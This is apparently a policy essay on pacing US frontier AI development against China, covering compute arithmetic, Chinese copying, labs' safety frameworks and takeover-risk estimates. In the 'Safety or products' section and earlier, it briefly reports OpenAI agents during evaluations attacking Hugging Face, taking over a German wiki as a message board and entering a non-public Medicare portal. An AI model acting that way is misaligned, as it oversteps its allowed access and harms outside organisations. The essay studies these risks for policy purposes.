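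Parrack's calculation starts from one leading laboratory in each country. He estimates that the American one's 3.5-fold advantage in compute makes its research something like 1.9 times as fast. The gain in speed is smaller because researchers can't split every problem into parts and work on them all at once. If speed grows as a power of compute, the power is

ln 1.9 / ln 3.5 ≈ 0.51,

so doubling a laboratory's compute makes its research about 1.4 times as fast. To work only as fast as its Chinese counterpart, the American laboratory needs the same amount of compute, which is 1/3.5 of what it has, or 29%. It could spend the other 71% on safety, security and customers. Parrack also suggests a middle course in which the laboratory spends twice what its Chinese counterpart does. That takes 57% of its compute, and it would still move 1.4 times as fast.

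The 29% doesn't depend on the figure of 1.9, since equal compute gives equal speed whatever the power is. It depends heavily on how much compute the Chinese laboratory has:

| Chinese laboratory's compute | American advantage | American research speed at full compute | Share of American compute needed to keep level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's amount | 3.5 times | 1.9 times | 29% |
| Twice as much, through leaks or sales | 1.75 times | 1.3 times | 57% |
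| 3.5 times as much | None | The same | 100% |

Parrack specifies that the 1.9 figure applies "at equal capability", which is the most important assumption. AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, so a laboratory with better models gets more out of each chip. This helps the Americans while they are ahead, and they might need less than 29%, but it would work against them if they fell behind.

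He considers three ways his argument might fail. One is that China pools its compute while the United States can't. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* supports this worry, arguing that each country's total compute matters less than whether China can gather enough chips for at least one laboratory to match the Americans. CSIS thought China already had enough chips for training runs that used around 100,000, as the leading American runs then did, but expected a single frontier model to need millions by 2030.

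By Parrack's figures, if China put half its national compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have (9 − 0.5)/0.5 = 17 times as much compute as China left over for everything else. But this treats each country as one pool, and American companies don't share their chips with competitors. For a single American company, the effect of a Chinese project with half the country's compute depends on how much of that compute the leading Chinese laboratory already has. If the laboratory has a quarter, the project would double its compute and cut the American company's advantage from 3.5 times to 1.75 times. If it has less than a seventh, the project would have more compute than the American company. Washington could respond by helping American companies pool their compute, but that would take time and probably require new law.

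Another worry is that export controls could fail after the United States slows down. The table shows that if leaks doubled the Chinese laboratory's compute, the American company could still keep level using a little over half of its own. If the Chinese laboratory had 3.5 times its current compute, any slowdown would make the American company lose ground. Pacing therefore makes the controls more important, and anyone who supports both pacing and large chip sales to China has to explain how the United States would keep enough of a compute advantage to slow down.

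Parrack's remaining objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. If an American laboratory found itself D months behind and went back to full compute, it would gain 0.9 months on its rival every month and draw level after about 1.1 × D months. A four-month deficit would take about four and a half months to make up. This is reassuring if progress is steady, but much less so if the Chinese laboratory has just entered a period of rapid recursive self-improvement, because the assumption of equal capability then fails just when the American laboratory most needs to catch up.

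Parrack also questions whether pacing would slow development at all. By October 2026, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a company that tested more carefully might have avoided some of those delays. This argument is plausible, but most of the evidence for it comes from one company in one bad year.

### Why the gap has stayed small

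Epoch AI put the average American lead at three months in one estimate and four in the next. If American laboratories did research 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones, that lead should grow by nearly 11 months every year. Either the 1.9 is too high or Chinese developers make up the difference in some other way, most obviously by copying. If they do it by copying, their own research accounts for about 53% (1/1.9) of their progress, and American models and methods account for the rest.

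AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, reaches a similar conclusion in *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. It puts the raw lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, because Chinese developers would have no newer American models to distil and no new American methods to use. That implies China would advance at between a third and two thirds of its present pace, and Parrack's figures fall in the middle of that range. Both estimates are educated guesses. *America First*, a newsletter post from the same month, makes a similar argument about open models and describes it as speculation.

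If this is right, a year of extra time is possible even though the lead is shorter than a year. It also changes the meaning of Parrack's 29%. An American company that slowed to China's own research speed would gradually lose its lead, because Chinese developers would keep copying what it had already found. Once little was left to copy, the two would advance at the same pace, and the Americans would have a large reserve of compute but no lead in capability.

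Better security could protect the lead. If a Chinese laboratory stole every American result as soon as it was produced, the United States would have no lead, and faster American research would speed up both countries. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks that holding back capability while rushing to improve security could leave the United States further ahead when AI becomes superhuman than racing would. This depends on companies using the extra time to fix their security, which they have so far been slow to do.

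*America First* also raises the possibility of slowing only the release of new capabilities while companies continue internal work at nearly full speed. This would best preserve the lead, but it would do little about the danger that worries Amodei most, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own evaluations.

### The view that any slowdown helps China

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with President Trump that whoever wins AI wins. He sees two ways to win: owning the open-weight model everyone else builds on, or reaching superintelligence first. He thinks Amodei's plan endangers both. An evaluator can test a closed model before release and its owner can withdraw it later, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Rules that require an accountable owner would therefore discourage American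 open-weight models, while Alibaba's Qwen had three billion downloads in six months.

His point about open weights is fair, and slowing down at the frontier wouldn't address it. Chinese companies do lead in this part of the market, although downloads overstate the number of users because one company's servers may fetch the same files many times. But the difficulty comes from the safety tests, not the slowdown. Companies could train their best models more slowly and still publish good open ones.

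Leavy's case on superintelligence assumes that the winner can control what it builds, and the record of 2026 gives little reason for confidence about that. The case also assumes that Chinese developers will keep up their speed when American ones slow down, but they would slow down too if half of their progress comes from copying.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) argues that halting AI and then resuming from a worse position would be a blunder, but that pacing is different because a government can speed up when it is comfortable with security and slow down when institutions can't cope. Opponents often attack a unilateral halt, which few people propose. As Astral Codex Ten notes, even Pause AI, the campaign group with the most extreme demands, mainly asks for an international pause under a treaty that China would also sign.

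### Safety or products

The buffer argument assumes that a leader would use its spare time for safety, but companies could just as easily use it for products. Parrack's list of what OpenAI's agents did over the summer of 2026 suggests that safety work was behind schedule even while the American lead lasted. The agents took over a German software wiki to use as a message board and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of such activity.

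In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes that Amodei was very concerned about the risks, but not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf thinks outside evaluators won't change this, because bank supervisors are effective only when a government can impose serious penalties. Shareholders would add to the pressure to turn a lead into revenue.

Some AI companies have held back, however. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release so that selected partners could fix their software first, giving up some sales to improve defence. OpenAI paused training and cancelled a release, but it did so after its models had failed, which is different from planning to use a lead for safety. The clearest evidence would be how each company divides its compute, but outsiders don't have those figures.

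Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how they divide their compute and let an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, an imaginary company spends 64% of its compute on improving capabilities, 19% on serving customers and 4% on other research, which includes safety. They would then cap the share that goes to capabilities. They roughly estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid recursive self-improvement) by about a year.

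Parrack's figures allow a rough estimate of how much this would reduce the lead. The cap would cut the imaginary company's research compute to 15/64, or 23%, of its former level. The company would then have 0.82 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart and work about 90% as fast, so it would lose a little over one month of lead in a year, plus any lead lost to Chinese copying. Larsen and Dean don't think the extra year would be enough to prevent AI from taking over. They want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

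A cap on capabilities research doesn't ensure that the freed compute goes to safety, and regulators would struggle to tell safety research from research that also makes models more capable. To address this, AI Futures Project suggests that companies spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and at least 25% on safety research whose code and results they must publish, with limited exceptions. A company that used the 25% to improve its models would fund the work alone but share the benefit with every competitor, so it would have little reason to try. The drawback is that safety researchers could no longer work freely with the company's secret methods, the ones that most need study.

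AI Futures Project also gives an example of how much the time might reduce risk. In it, the final stretch, from AI that fully automates coding to AI that dominates the best human experts at nearly everything, takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Careful regulation lowers this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead, which AI Futures Project converts into a limit of roughly 1% a month for each of three companies. Over 18 months, three companies at that limit would produce a total risk of about 42% (1 − 0.99⁵⁴). But pacing makes the period longer. Over 30 months, the same limit would allow a total risk of 60%, and the monthly limit would have to be about 0.6% to keep the total near 40%. Slowing down therefore reduces the total risk only if each company's monthly risk falls enough to offset the extra months.

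### Anthropic's second scenario

In the second scenario of its May 2026 paper, Anthropic describes a 2028 in which the US government hasn't acted and Chinese models are still only a few months behind American ones. Chinese laboratories distill American models and also use them to do their own AI research. China gains more from AI than the United States does, because it has put its slightly weaker models to better use.

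The most alarming consequences are for security. Chinese military hackers have got into more critical infrastructure in the United States and most other countries, and could disrupt it. Democracies developed AI first but have no security advantage from it. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres across the world, which gives the Chinese government influence over the markets that depend on them.

Anthropic says in the paper's introduction that in this future Chinese companies catch up with the frontier and even overtake America, but in the scenario itself China is still a few months behind. The measured gap at the end of 2026 was also a few months. Anthropic's bad outcome for 2028 therefore largely continues today's gap with much more powerful models, so if a lead of a few months is too small for safety, today's lead is already too small.

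Anthropic says little about what it would do itself in that world. The paper warns that a close race would create pressure to release untested models hastily, but in its scenario neither Anthropic nor anyone else does so. Anthropic does not say whether it would slow down, keep pace or accept second place, and it sets no minimum lead below which it would change its own behaviour. All three of its requests are for government action. The omission is understandable in a paper written for policymakers, but readers who accept the warning may want to know whether Anthropic expects to resist that pressure.

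### What the safety frameworks allow

The companies give part of the answer in their safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards a model needs before they train or release it. In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 mainly because of a collective action problem, in which less careful companies would take the lead if Anthropic paused while others went ahead. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

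Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the recommendations, but it has adopted "competitor-contingent commitments" that apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too.

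For models that could help people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons, the split between Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry makes little difference. Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections and expects to meet the industry standard. The split matters more for models that could replace all of Anthropic's own researchers or double the pace of AI progress. Amodei's account of how much AI had sped up research by September suggests that this threshold may be close. For these models, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong case that even attackers backed by the most capable states couldn't use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require the fourth of RAND's five security levels. Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious security research, monitor all its internal AI development, test its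 models' behaviour and publish the results with outside review. These are substantial promises, but they don't commit Anthropic to meeting the standard it recommends.

Critics objected at once. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the February version, complains that Anthropic no longer commits to withholding a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first. In April Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks fit, even if the policy doesn't require it. Any company can do that, and a duty to pause would be worth much more to the public.

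OpenAI had written a similar exception a year before, in an April 2025 update. The company said that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Before doing so, OpenAI would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared.

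OpenAI's normal rule, set out in its *Preparedness Framework*, is stricter. The company doesn't release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI (2026) said in May that this framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

Google DeepMind also said, in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It described some of the safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole.

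A careless competitor in either the United States or China could trigger any of these conditions, so a long lead over China wouldn't by itself keep the safeguards in place. The lead determines how long American companies have before a Chinese model gives them an excuse to relax their safeguards. If a Chinese company releases an open-weight model with weak safeguards four months after an American model reaches the same level of danger, OpenAI's stricter rule is secure from Chinese competition for about four months.

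Such clauses have a reasonable defence, which is that once anyone can download a dangerous model, a company that withholds an equally dangerous one prevents little additional harm. This argument is strong for misuse, since a terrorist needs only one model, but weak for loss of control, because a second poorly controlled system is a second chance for something to go wrong. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective at least prevents the worst result in *Racing to the Precipice*, in which teams undercut each other until no precautions are left. With that requirement, companies could lower their precautions only to about the level of the least careful company, though that level could still be very low.

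### Choices for a developer whose lead is gone

A developer that lost its lead could speed up, keep its safeguards and fall behind, or press for an agreement. The frameworks do not rule out any of these.

AI Futures Project, which is not an AI company, has published the clearest plan for speeding up. It argues that the United States can risk slowing down because it can accelerate again "if Chinese dominance becomes imminent", and it would raise the limit on acceptable risk if China sped up. This could make a government that fears losing more willing to accept a slowdown, but safeguards would be weakest when models were most capable and the two countries were closest. Returning to full speed would also take time, because a company would by then have promised much of its compute to customers. The company might not learn that a Chinese laboratory had caught up until that laboratory released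 a model.

No developer has promised to keep its safeguards and accept falling behind. Anthropic's old pause clause came closest, but Anthropic dropped it, arguing that a responsible company that fell behind would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the rest of the industry. That would be a real loss, but the same reasoning would justify matching almost any competitor, however reckless. To limit this reasoning, a company would have to name the safeguards it would keep even in last place. Anthropic has done some of this in the plans it intends to carry out regardless of what others do. OpenAI's leaders have written that laboratories should be willing to give up superintelligence rather than surrender human control, but they haven't made this a rule.

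Pressing for a deal would gain the most time. AI Futures Project estimates that the United States could gain at most a year or so by slowing down alone, while an international agreement could gain years and perhaps decades. An agreement would also reduce the security each company needs, since under Anthropic's policy, developers bound by the same enforceable rules wouldn't have to treat one another as threats to their models. Amodei's plan includes talks with China but not an end to the chip controls.

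People disagree about whether a shrinking lead would help such talks. Anthropic expects the United States and its allies to get the best terms if they negotiate while far ahead. Salib and his co-author Simon Goldstein think China will refuse a permanent second place, which suggests that both sides might accept an equal bargain more easily if the gap were narrower. But a government that planned to negotiate only after losing its lead would have given up the threat that Salib and Goldstein want it to use.

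Any of these courses would need an agreed sign that the lead was eroding. OpenAI's clause has one, a rival's release of a high-risk system, but OpenAI decides whether a release qualifies. Anthropic has a target lead of 12 to 24 months but no trigger, and AI Futures Project doesn't define when dominance becomes imminent. The lag on any one day would be a poor trigger because it depends so much on release dates. An average over a year would be steadier but slow to show a real change.

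The ratio of compute between leading laboratories would give earlier warning of a shrinking lead, since chips arrive before the models they train. A confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights would be more urgent, because it could eliminate the lead in capability overnight without changing any published score.
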